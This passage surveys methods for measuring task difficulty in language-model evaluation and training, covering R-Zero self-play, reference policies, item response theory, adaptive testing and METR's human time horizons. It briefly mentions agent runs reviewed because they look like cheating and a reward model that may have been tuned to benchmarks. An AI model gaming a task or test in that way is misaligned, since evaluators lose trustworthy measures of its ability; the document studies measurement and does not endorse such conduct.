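A reference policy is especially useful when the tasks change along with the policy. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers them. No stored answers exist, so the system collects ten answers from the Solver and treats the most frequent one as correct. If s is the share of the ten that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

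1 − 2|s − 0.5|

less a penalty for repeating similar questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains for 15 steps on questions for which three to seven of the ten answers agreed, and the next round begins with a Challenger that trains against the improved Solver.

Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and tested the original model and three Solver checkpoints on all 600. They treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. The table gives accuracy in percent.

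| Questions written for | Original model | Solver, step 15 | Solver, step 30 | Solver, step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (steps 1–15) | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Round 2 (steps 16–30) | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| Round 3 (steps 31–45) | 44.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 |

At the end of each round, the Solver's accuracy on that round's questions was 59.0%, then 51.5%, then 50.5%. The questions became harder for a fixed reference model, the Solver from step 15, whose accuracy was 59.0% on the first set and 47.0% on the third. The step-45 Solver scored 3.5 points more than the step-15 Solver on the third set, so the Solver improved on those questions even though the end-of-round accuracy fell. If we change the questions first and the Solver second, the overall fall of 8.5 points splits into −12.0 from the questions and +3.5 from the Solver. The reverse order gives −10.5 from the questions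 and +2.0 from the Solver. Averaging the two orders, as Kitagawa's formula does, gives −11.25 points for the questions and +2.75 for the Solver.

The Challenger had aimed each question set at the Solver as it stood when the round began. The original model, the step-15 Solver and the step-30 Solver scored 48.0%, 53.0% and 45.0%, each on the set aimed at it. All three scores are near the 50% target and do not measure progress.

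With 200 questions and accuracy near one half, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two separate sets has a standard error of about 5 points. The fall of 12 points is 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a real change. The Solver's gains are less certain. Two models that attempt the same questions can be compared more precisely, but even if their results differed on only a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points. The Solver's average score on seven fixed mathematics benchmarks rose by about 6.5 points, which is stronger evidence that it improved.

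The order of difficulty changes when the original model is the reference. It scores 48.0%, 52.5% and 44.0%, which makes the second set the easiest, while all three Solvers score highest on the first. The 4.5-point difference between the original model's first two scores is smaller than its standard error, so the change in order may be due to chance. However, the step-15 Solver had just trained on questions from the same source as the first set, so some of its 59.0% may come from practice on that style of question. The original model had trained on none of the sets, and its score falls by only 4 points from the first to the third. The evidence that the questions became harder is therefore weaker than the 12-point fall suggests.

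Even the questions that became harder for every model may not have required better mathematics. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check whether they made sense. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The others had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or ambiguous definitions. R-Zero's filter lowered the share further, because a faulty question tends to produce scattered answers, which the filter uses as the sign of a question at the right level. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter were valid.

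No solver can reliably match the stored answer to a question that has no correct answer, so an invalid question has a low pass rate under any reference policy. Suppose a fixed model solves 70% of valid questions in every round and never gets credit for an invalid one. Its accuracy would fall from 54% to 28% as the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%, even if the valid questions got no harder. This calculation can't be applied directly to the R-Zero table, which covers only the first three rounds and uses a different sample. However, Huang and colleagues report that the answers chosen by majority vote matched GPT-4o's for 79% of the first set and 63% of the third. Agreement would fall this way if questions were becoming harder, more often invalid, or both.

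Li and colleagues also found many questions that differed only in wording or numbers. In a sample of 200 from the filtered fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5%. Results on near-copies tend to be correlated, so a sample like this carries less information than 200 unrelated questions, and the usual standard error is too small.

The team tested whether the faulty questions mattered for training by comparing two sets of 1,273 questions. Both included the same 766 valid questions, but one also had 507 invalid questions and the other had repaired versions of those 507. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9% on seven benchmarks, compared with 46.5% for the other. Ordinary datasets also contain faulty tasks, which collect in the hardest band under any reference policy. Unless someone checks that band, accuracy on it will stop rising at a level unrelated to the policy being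 measured.

### Testing against earlier opponents

Researchers in evolutionary computing faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they began to evolve competing populations of programs. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019), simulated predator robots evolve to catch prey robots, which evolve to escape. A predator's score depends on the prey it meets, so a steady score could mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving equally fast. Biologists call the second case the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

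The usual solution is to test current individuals against opponents saved from earlier generations. After 150,000 generations, Simione and Nolfi's predators scored about 0.25 against the prey of their own time but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The prey also improved, scoring about 0.75 against current predators and 0.9 against the early ones. The R-Zero table similarly tests generations against each other, since each column holds the Solver fixed and changes the questions, and each row does the reverse.

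An agent can get better at beating old opponents without getting better in general. Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress: local (against current opponents), historical (against earlier ones) and global (against opponents in general). They describe an earlier experiment in which robots evolved against an archive of past champions. The robots kept improving against the archive but were less effective overall than robots evolved without it. One way to check for global progress is to test against opponents from a separate repetition of the experiment. For language models, tasks not used in training serve the same purpose.

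The reference doesn't have to be strong. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes how Noble and Watson evolved poker players and added a few strategies they had written by hand. These strategies were far from optimal, but they never changed, so the researchers could use them to check whether the evolving players had improved.

### Random policies as the reference

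The simplest reference policy is one that has learned nothing. In robotics, some researchers estimate a task's difficulty by random weight guessing. They fill a neural network with random numbers, let it control the robot for several episodes without training, record the total reward, and repeat this with thousands of other random networks. If some of them do well, the task is probably easy.

Policy information capacity (PIC) turns these results into one number. It is the mutual information between a network's weights Θ and its total reward R,

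PIC = H(R) − E[H(R | Θ)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is the average over the random networks. If knowing the weights removes most of the uncertainty about the reward, PIC is high, and the method rates the task as easy. A related measure, POIC, replaces the total reward with whether the robot behaved optimally.

In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) tested both measures on robot-arm tasks whose order of difficulty was known. In each task, the arm had to move its tip to a target. A two-link arm is harder to control than a one-link arm of the same total length because its joints affect each other. A dense reward, which improves as the tip approaches the target, is normally easier to learn from than a sparse one, which improves only when the tip arrives. The team also trained policies on these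 tasks to check the order. Yet PIC rated the two-link arm easier than the one-link arm, and POIC rated sparse rewards easier than dense ones. Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that random guessing fails when good policies are so rare that thousands of guesses seldom find one.

Language models are an extreme case of this. A model with random weights produces meaningless text, so it would fail almost every mathematics problem, and all of them would have a difficulty of about 1. Random guessing is a useful baseline only when there are few possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test.

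### What changes when the reference or its budget changes

*MagicBeanStalk* treats difficulty as a property of a problem, a policy and a rollout budget together. Switching from GPT-5-nano to gpt-oss-120b reclassified 32.3% of the problems, but this figure depends on which problems were chosen. None of them had been in GPT-5-nano's always-solved group, so every problem that gpt-oss-120b always solved counted as reclassified.

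The token limit had a large effect even with the same policy. When the developers raised gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems that it failed in all eight rollouts fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. About two thirds of the problems that had seemed hard needed longer answers or luckier samples. If a developer freezes bands at the shorter limit, the hard band will contain many problems with long solutions. A policy that learns to write more concisely could then make large gains in that band without learning any new mathematics.

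The remedy is to record why each rollout failed. *MagicBeanStalk* counts a problem as truly hard only if its answer has been verified and all eight rollouts are wrong and ended before the token limit. A developer can put problems with cut-off rollouts in a separate band, or rerun the reference policy with a longer limit before freezing the difficulty bands. The limit must also stay the same across the checkpoints under test. On eight mathematics benchmarks, raising only the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens increased gpt-oss-120b's average accuracy from 61.2% to 78.9%, a larger gain than many training runs achieve.

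The reference's training data can also distort the bands. A model that has seen a problem and its answer may solve it easily, however hard it is for other models. Before using the test problems, Duan compared them with several public training sets and found that one set contained 89% of the problems considered from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. A model trained on that set would be a poor reference for those problems.

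A biased reference affects the meaning of the bands more than the comparison between checkpoints. Even if a developer assigned tasks to bands by tossing a coin, each band would contain the same tasks at every checkpoint, so its gain would still be a valid measure of progress on them, although the labels "easy" and "hard" would be meaningless. With a real reference, a gain on the hard band is accurately described as a gain "on tasks that this model, with this budget, solved less than a third of the time". A second reference from another model family can help show how far the result applies to tasks that are hard for other models.

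A reference policy also can't rank the difficulty of tasks within the group it always solves or the group it always fails. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b solved about 81.5% of a collection of 78,000 problems in all eight rollouts and failed 6.3% in all eight, leaving only 12.2% with a measured pass rate in between. More rollouts help to some extent. Kim and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row show with 95% confidence that the pass rate is below about 1.2%. But this upper bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of rollouts, so showing that a pass rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Even with more rollouts, a problem that needs one more idea and a problem far beyond the model may both have a measured pass rate of zero.

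Switching to a different reference model usually takes less compute than adding thousands of rollouts. A weaker reference would separate by difficulty some of the problems that gpt-oss-120b always solves, and a stronger one would do the same for some that it always fails. To separate both the easiest and the hardest problems, a developer needs several reference models and a way to put their results on one scale.

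## Difficulty calibrated on a frozen population of models

Item response theory (IRT) puts the results of many solvers on one scale. Psychologists developed it for tests taken by people, but the solvers can equally be a reference population of language models. The simplest version, the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model, gives each solver an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and predicts

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

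A solver whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. One unit of extra ability raises the pass rate to 0.73, and two units raise it to 0.88. On every task, each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

The two-parameter (2PL) model replaces θ − b with a(θ − b). The discrimination a controls how sharply the pass rate rises with ability. For a solver one unit above a task's difficulty, the pass rate is 0.88 if a = 2 but only 0.62 if a = 0.5. The three-parameter (3PL) model adds a guessing level c:

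P(correct) = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

On a question with four options and c = 0.25, a solver whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time.

### One policy cannot separate ability from difficulty

Suppose three tasks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and training raises the policy's ability from 0 to 1.

| Difficulty b | Pass rate at θ = 0 | Pass rate at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
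| −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The pass rates in the last column would be the same if the policy's ability had stayed at 0 and every task had become one unit easier. The pass rate depends only on the difference θ − b, so more rollouts would give a more precise estimate of that difference without showing whether θ or b had changed. A developer who re-estimates difficulty from each checkpoint has this problem.

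With a single model, IRT gives no information about task difficulty beyond the pass rate. Rearranging the 1PL formula gives b = θ − log(p/(1 − p)), so each task's difficulty b is just its pass rate p on another scale, shifted by the model's unknown ability θ. Zhang and colleagues note this equivalence in *Beyond the Singular*.

Results from other models can show whether the policy improved or the tasks became easier. Suppose a second model originally passed the three tasks at rates of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12 and has not been trained since. If the tasks had become easier by one unit, its pass rates would now be 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. If its pass rates are unchanged, the policy must have improved. In practice the tasks don't change, so a developer can estimate their difficulties from other models once and reuse them.

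The scale still has no natural zero or unit. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and that the discriminations can be adjusted to offset any stretching of the scale. They set the average ability of their 114 models to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1. Other conventions also work, but the scale has to stay fixed when a new checkpoint arrives, because if the latest checkpoint always defined zero, its ability could never rise.

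### From a population to a frozen scale

The developer chooses models that differ widely in ability and origin, leaving out the policy to be measured. Each model attempts every task under the same prompt, rollout budget and checker. The developer then estimates the abilities and difficulties that together best explain all the passes and failures, checks how well these estimates predict the results, and freezes the task difficulties along with the zero and unit of the scale.

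From then on, each new checkpoint needs only one new number. If it passes task i in k_i of G rollouts, its ability is the θ that maximises

Σ_i [k_i log P_i(θ) + (G − k_i) log(1 − P_i(θ))]

where P_i(θ) is the pass rate predicted from the frozen task values. Under the 1PL model, this θ makes the predicted number of passes equal the observed number. In the three-task example, the later pass rates add up to 2.11, and only θ = 1 predicts that total.

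The estimate's standard error is about 1/√(G Σ P_i(1 − P_i)). With eight rollouts on each of the three tasks, it is 0.48, too large to show a gain of one unit with much confidence. With 300 tasks spread evenly over the same three difficulties, it falls to 0.05.

If two checkpoints attempt the same tasks equally often, a 1PL ability estimate ranks them in the same order as their overall accuracy. Unlike overall accuracy, the estimate also predicts the pass rate at each difficulty and can be used to compare checkpoints that attempted different tasks.

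Developers can also use frozen difficulties to group tasks into bands. For example, a developer might label every task with b above 1 as hard and report each checkpoint's measured pass rate on those tasks. Comparisons on frozen bands remain valid even when the IRT model fits badly, whereas ability estimates depend on that model being right.

### Why average failure rates are not enough

A simpler measure of difficulty is each task's average failure rate over the population. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue against this on the grounds that difficulty should also depend on how capable the failing models are. But if every model attempts every task equally often and there is no guessing level, the 1PL model ranks the tasks in the same order as their average failure rates. A developer who only wants to know which third of the tasks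 is hardest could then use either method.

The methods differ in how they space tasks. Suppose half the population has an ability of −3 and half has 3. Raising a task's difficulty from 0 to 1 then raises its average failure rate only from 0.50 to 0.55, because the weak models fail either version and the strong ones usually pass both. In a population where every model has an ability of 0, the same change raises the failure rate from 0.50 to 0.73. A band defined by failure rates therefore covers a different range of difficulty in each population.

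Failure rates are also misleading when different models attempt different tasks. Models with an ability of 0 fail a task with a difficulty of 1 in 73% of attempts, but models with an ability of 2 fail it in only 27%. If a developer tested old tasks on old models and new tasks on new models, two equally hard tasks could have very different failure rates. IRT can correct for this if enough models or tasks appear in both sets of results.

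Difficulty estimates also depend on the choice of IRT model. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) refitted their 2PL difficulties with the 1PL model, and the two sets of values correlated at 0.894. Switching models could therefore move tasks near a cutoff into a different band, even on the same data.

### Twelve models for 21 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues estimated task difficulties for 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and other fields. For 21 of the benchmarks, they used 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. To choose the models, they divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers of equal width, drew one model at random from each, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. Each model attempted each task 4 to 32 times. For the other four benchmarks, which test agents, they used published results from 15 to 66 models.

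Before fitting, Sun and colleagues ran four checks on the results. Two tested whether the models and tasks had pass rates far enough from 0 and 1 to be informative. The other two counted inversions, in which a model does worse on a task than a model that is weaker overall, or does worse on one task than on another that is harder overall. Three more checks tested whether the fitting program settled on stable values. All 25 benchmarks passed all seven checks, but the limits are loose, since up to 30% of the comparisons may be inversions. Inversions made up 10% of the comparisons between tasks on AIME 2024 and 29% on a set of logic puzzles.

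The team also refitted each of the 21 benchmarks 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. For every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. This shows that no one model determines the difficulties, but not that 12 other models would give the same values, because each refit used 11 of the original 12.

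The 1PL model did better than the 2PL model on 21 of the 25 benchmarks under a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. On the other four, the 2PL fits had convergence problems. That supports using the 1PL model with this population, but it isn't evidence that all the tasks discriminate equally well, because twelve models may be too few to estimate a separate discrimination for every task.

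### Gains in ranges that hold no tasks

Once the tasks are on a scale, a developer can see which difficulties a benchmark leaves out. Sun and colleagues rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and measured the widest gap between neighbouring tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Widest gap | Five widest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.217 | 0.539 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
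| HumanEval | 164 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.058 | 0.175 |

Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. Having more tasks helps narrow the gap, but HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 tasks, has a wider gap than AIME 2025, which has 30.

Sun and colleagues prove that these gaps limit what a benchmark can detect. Suppose a policy improves only on tasks within a range of width w. If w is no larger than the widest gap, the whole improvement may fall where the benchmark has no tasks. In that case, the results before and after training have the same distribution, so no number of rollouts can reveal the change. If w is larger than the widest gap, at least one task must lie inside the range, so enough rollouts will show the improvement.

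This result covers the worst case, in which an improvement starts and stops abruptly inside a gap. Such an improvement can't occur under the 1PL model, because a rise in θ raises the pass rate at every difficulty. The gaps therefore matter most when training affects one range of difficulty far more than the rest. The gap widths are also uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.017 to 0.041, so the order of the three AIME and HumanEval rows could easily be different.

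A developer can fill a gap without refitting the whole scale. The same 12 models attempt a new task, and the program estimates only the task's difficulty, holding the models' abilities at their frozen values. Sun and colleagues used this method to guide a language model that rewrote existing problems until their difficulty was near the middle of a gap. After people had checked the answers, adding three new tasks to each benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

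### How many distinct models a population contains

Leaderboards offer much larger populations, but many of their entries are near-copies. Paquin and Jain fitted a 2PL model to the answers of 1,000 open-weights models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The 1,000 entries came from 869 distinct checkpoints, which belonged to only 50 combinations of model family and size.

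Paquin and Jain argue that this redundancy does little harm to the question difficulties but makes any statistic that counts models look more certain than it is. When they split the population at random into two groups of 500, the difficulties from the two groups correlated at 0.992, but a random split puts relatives of the same models in both groups, so high agreement is expected. The correlation was 0.832 when they compared 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, with 606 more recent ones. Estimation noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.967, so the relative difficulty of the questions did differ somewhat between early and recent models.

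Land and Bikel screened their population for redundancy before fitting. They compared which questions each pair of models answered correctly and avoided pairs whose results correlated at 0.8 or more. The remaining 114 models include small open models and the strongest commercial ones.

Running the same models more often is no substitute for adding different ones. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated rollouts reduce the noise in a model's results but don't add another solver. In their simulations, the error in the task values fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N for populations of N = 100 or more, so halving the error took about four times as many models.

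Their method, fractional-response IRT, gets more information from each model. On a multiple-choice question, it can use the probability q that the model assigns to the correct option, instead of recording only whether the answer was right. The fitting program then maximises the sum of

q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

over all models and questions, where P is the pass rate predicted by the 2PL model. If q is 1 or 0, this is the usual formula for a right or wrong answer. In one simulation with 100 tasks, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong results reduced the error slightly more than adding 100 further models with right-or-wrong results. The size of this advantage depends on how noisy the probabilities are, which the simulation had to assume.

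For a reasoning model, the probability is usually unavailable because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A developer can enter the measured pass rate k/G as q instead, although this is noisier than an exact probability. Adding right-or-wrong results to an existing set of 100 models with probabilities initially made the estimates worse, because the method weighted both kinds of data equally.

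The format of the results can also shift the ability scale. Takayama and Shimizu found 22 models with MMLU results in both formats, from two different leaderboards. The right-or-wrong results tended to give higher ability estimates than the probabilities. A model that always assigns 0.6 to the correct option scores 0.6 when graded by probability and 1 when graded right or wrong, since it always picks that option. Differences in prompts may also have contributed. A developer who switched formats between checkpoints could report an improvement even if the policy had not changed.

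### Short tests chosen to suit the checkpoint

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses frozen task values to shorten tests. Its system, ATLAS, covers five benchmarks, with 3PL values from over 3,000 models. ATLAS starts with an ability estimate of 0 for the tested model. After each answer, it updates the estimate and picks the next question at random from the five most informative at that ability. It asks at least 30 questions, then stops when the standard error is small enough or when it reaches 500 questions. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 5,600 questions in ATLAS's bank, 41 questions were enough to estimate a model's overall accuracy to within about two percentage points on average.

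Under the 1PL model, a question's information about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of passing, so it is highest at a pass rate of 50%. An adaptive test therefore selects much the same tasks as a training filter that selects for middling pass rates. Suppose a checkpoint with an ability of 0 gets tasks with a difficulty of 0, and a later checkpoint with an ability of 1 gets tasks with a difficulty of 1. Each passes half of its tasks, so their accuracy is the same despite the improvement. The ability estimate still rises from 0 to 1 because the difficulties are frozen. Li, Tang and colleagues describe a related system, Fluid Benchmarking, which tracks models this way during pretraining, using task values from 102 models.

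This works only if the task values are right, so the team also checked the fit using RMSEA, a statistic that measures how far the pattern of results departs from the model's predictions. By convention, a value below 0.05 is good and one above 0.10 is poor. ATLAS scored between 0.044 and 0.069 on the five benchmarks. MetaBench, an earlier tool for shortening benchmarks, scored between 0.042 and 0.139, and TinyBenchmarks, another such tool, scored in the hundreds. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute the TinyBenchmarks values to fitting up to 15 separate abilities to only 395 models.

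### Wrong answer keys

Faulty tasks look hard to a population of models, just as they do to a single reference policy. Paquin and Jain matched 5,984 MMLU questions to an earlier human review, which had flagged 374 as faulty. The flagged questions had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others.

A population can also help to find such tasks. Stronger models do better than weaker ones on a hard but valid question, but often do worse on one with a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel test for this with a four-parameter model that includes a ceiling d, which the pass rate approaches as ability grows. They fit every question with d = 1 and again with d = 0, then compare how well each fit explains the results. Of the 200 questions that most favoured d = 0, 95% had wrong answer keys, according to labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' judgments. A developer can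 remove such questions before freezing the bands.

### When the population includes the policy or its relatives

Calibrating difficulty on a population of models makes it independent of the policy only if the population excludes the policy. Suppose a developer includes the policy in a population of 12, refits the scale at every checkpoint, and sets the population's average ability to zero each time. If the policy's ability rises by 1 while the others stay the same, the average rises by 1/12. Resetting the average to zero subtracts that amount from every ability, so the policy's reported gain is 0.92. If six of the 12 are versions of the policy and all six improve by 1, the reported gain is only 0.50.

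Freezing the scale removes this error, but related models in the population can still affect the difficulty ratings. If half the population belongs to the policy's family, tasks that suit that family will be rated easier than they are for other models. If the population includes the starting checkpoint and its calibration rollouts also serve as its baseline, regression to the mean still produces a false gain, though a smaller one.

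Excluding a model's relatives from the population seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Li, Tang and colleagues removed all 321 models of the Mixtral family from ATLAS's population for ARC, a set of science questions, and tested the family using values estimated from the remaining 3,296 models. At the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for a random selection of held-out models. This error is the difference between the ability estimates from a short test and from the full set of questions. Both estimates use the same frozen values, so a bias that affected them equally would not change the error. A better test compares the accuracy predicted from ability with the measured accuracy, and by that measure the error rose from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points.

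### When the policy outgrows the population

As a policy improves, it may pass nearly every task in the set, and its results then provide little information about its ability. With eight rollouts on each of 300 tasks, spread evenly over difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.05 at an ability of 1 but 0.13 at an ability of 4. If every rollout passes, the best-fitting ability is infinite, and the estimate stays finite only with an extra assumption about which abilities are plausible.

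The best-fitting difficulty of a task that no model in the population solves is infinite. Sun and colleagues' fitting method gives these tasks finite values by assuming that difficulties follow a bell curve around zero. When a stronger policy starts to solve them, its estimated ability therefore depends partly on that assumption. ATLAS leaves such tasks out, along with those that more than 95% of models solve and those where success hardly correlates with overall score. This makes the remaining difficulty values more reliable, but removes the tasks on which a stronger policy's progress might first appear.

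Newer models are harder to measure on an old scale even before they reach its limits. Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At the strictest stopping rule, the average error in the later models' estimated ability was 0.126, 50% higher than for a random selection of held-out models. Many public populations are now well behind the strongest models, so a developer who measures a strong policy on a scale calibrated on one of them should first check how many tasks the policy still fails.

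### When some tasks become easier than others

Using frozen difficulties means assuming that two models of equal ability have the same pass rate on a given task. Violations of this assumption are called differential item functioning. To look for them in MMLU, Paquin and Jain sorted models into ten groups by ability and compared model families within each group. They found moderate or large differences from the 319 Llama models on 43% of questions for the Mixtral family, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. In all three families, the share was about seven percentage points higher for STEM questions than for other questions.

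These differences are between families, and may be larger than those between checkpoints of one training run. But reinforcement learning can also affect tasks unevenly. In Kim and colleagues' frozen bands, training questions that the starting model had solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts gained 36.6 percentage points, almost a fivefold rise in the odds of success if they started near the middle of that range. A single change in θ can't describe progress on both these and the harder questions, because under the 1PL model the same change would have added about 3.5 points to questions solved one to four times, and they gained only 0.6.

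A leaked answer has a more concentrated effect. Suppose a policy with an ability of 0 memorises the answer to the hardest of the three example tasks and doesn't change otherwise.

| Difficulty b | Measured pass rate | Predicted at θ = 1.22 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | +0.45 |

The best-fitting ability rises from 0 to 1.22, although the policy has learned only one answer. The differences between measured and predicted pass rates reveal the problem, so a developer should publish them for each band or topic alongside the ability estimate. They can't reveal training that raises the log-odds of passing by the same amount on every task. If leaked answers had this effect, the results would look exactly like a gain in ability, so freezing the difficulties would not separate ability from difficulty.

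Land and Bikel looked for uneven performance by holding the task values fixed and estimating each model's ability separately on each part of their benchmarks. Reward models, which score other models' responses, did better than their own average on tests of human preference and worse on mathematics. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability.

Wrong answer keys can also help detect benchmark leaks, since a capable model should usually disagree with them. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the faulty keys 78% of the time, while comparable models matched them 38% of the time. Land and Bikel suggest that its large training set may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but its answers alone can't show which happened.

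Zhang and colleagues prefer a model's own pass rate to any population-based measure of difficulty, because a task that is easy for most models may be hard for the one under study. The model's own pass rate is suitable for choosing training tasks, but showing that a task is unusually hard for that model requires comparing it with a population.

### When one difficulty axis does not fit

A single ability can also fail because the tasks require several skills. Paquin and Jain tested this by giving each model separate abilities for MMLU's STEM and non-STEM questions. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but using both predicted held-out answers better than using one. Even this small difference between the abilities can change which models look best. Of the top 50 models overall, 11 were not among the top 50 on STEM questions. Most of that may be due to the smaller number of STEM questions,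 since random sets of the same size displaced about seven models.

A correlation of 0.965 across a population of models is weak evidence of what happens within one training run. Models on a leaderboard differ mainly in size and general quality, which affect most subjects together. A policy trained only on mathematics may improve only in mathematics. Its estimated ability on a mixed benchmark would then depend mostly on how many of the questions were mathematical.

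Some subjects hardly fit a single ability scale even alone. Takayama and Shimizu fitted a separate 2PL model to each MMLU subject, using up to 6,544 model entries. One underlying factor accounted for 64% of the variation in results in high school psychology, but only 26% in abstract algebra and 21% in high school mathematics. For 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions, the estimated discrimination was zero, so a model's ability made no difference to its predicted success. The models had to pick an option without working through the problem, so many of their answers may have been close to guesses. A population of reasoning models might produce a much clearer scale from the same questions.

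It is hard to determine how many ability axes a benchmark needs from a small population of models. Sun and colleagues fitted item response models with two and three abilities to 15 of their smaller benchmarks, and most of the fits failed to converge. The benchmarks passed the checks for the 1PL model, which has a single ability, but passing doesn't rule out a second skill. A developer who trains on one subject can avoid relying on a single axis by calibrating that subject separately, or by reporting accuracy in frozen difficulty bands within each subject.

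Even on a scale that fits well, the units depend on the chosen models. When the standard deviation of their abilities sets the unit, a gain of 0.5 is a smaller improvement if the models are similar than if they range from very weak to very strong. A reader who doesn't know the population can't tell from that number what new kinds of work the policy can do.

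## Difficulty measured by the time humans need

Task difficulty can be measured in hours of human work, a unit that most readers already understand and that doesn't depend on which models a developer has picked. METR, a research institute, labels each task with its human solve time, the time a person with stated skills needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the human solve time at which a model's predicted success rate equals a chosen level, usually 50%.

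### Who the testers are and which runs count

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, most of them from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task involves working out from example files how to convert data between two formats, then writing a script to do it. The other seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, are research engineering problems rated at eight hours each.

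METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, the testers generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The testers start with little or no knowledge of the project and work as fast as they can. A blog post, *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, adds that METR paid them extra for speed or success. A run failed if the tester gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

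METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the durations of successful human runs only. If one run took an hour and another took four, the task's human time is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.5. For RE-Bench tasks, METR instead always sets the human time at eight hours, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

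Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human runs, totalling 2,529 hours. Testers succeeded in 236 of 249 runs on the single-step tasks but in only 286 of 558 on the longer ones. The time labels leave out failed runs, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in one and two hours, and two others give up but would have needed four and eight hours. The label would be 1.4 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, whereas the geometric mean of all four would be 2.8 hours.

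Researchers estimated how long humans would take on 21 HCAST tasks that had no human timing. For such tasks, METR now also uses estimates from experts, or times from the trial runs that check whether a task works.

### From success rates to a horizon

Each agent, meaning a model together with the software that lets it use tools, then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. It marks each run as a success or a failure, after people have reviewed any runs that look like cheating. Then it fits the formula

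P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the task's human time and the fit chooses h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the formula gives 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Item response theory uses a similar logistic formula, but here the difficulty, log₂ t, comes from people instead of from model results.

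Suppose β is 0.6 and training doubles a policy's horizon from 60 to 120 minutes.

| Human time t | Predicted success at h = 60 | Predicted success at h = 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 hours | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The tasks keep their labels as the model improves, so the rise from 0.23 to 0.35 counts as progress on four-hour tasks. If the bands were based on the model's current pass rate, with the hard band ending at one third, the same gain would have moved these tasks out of the hard band.

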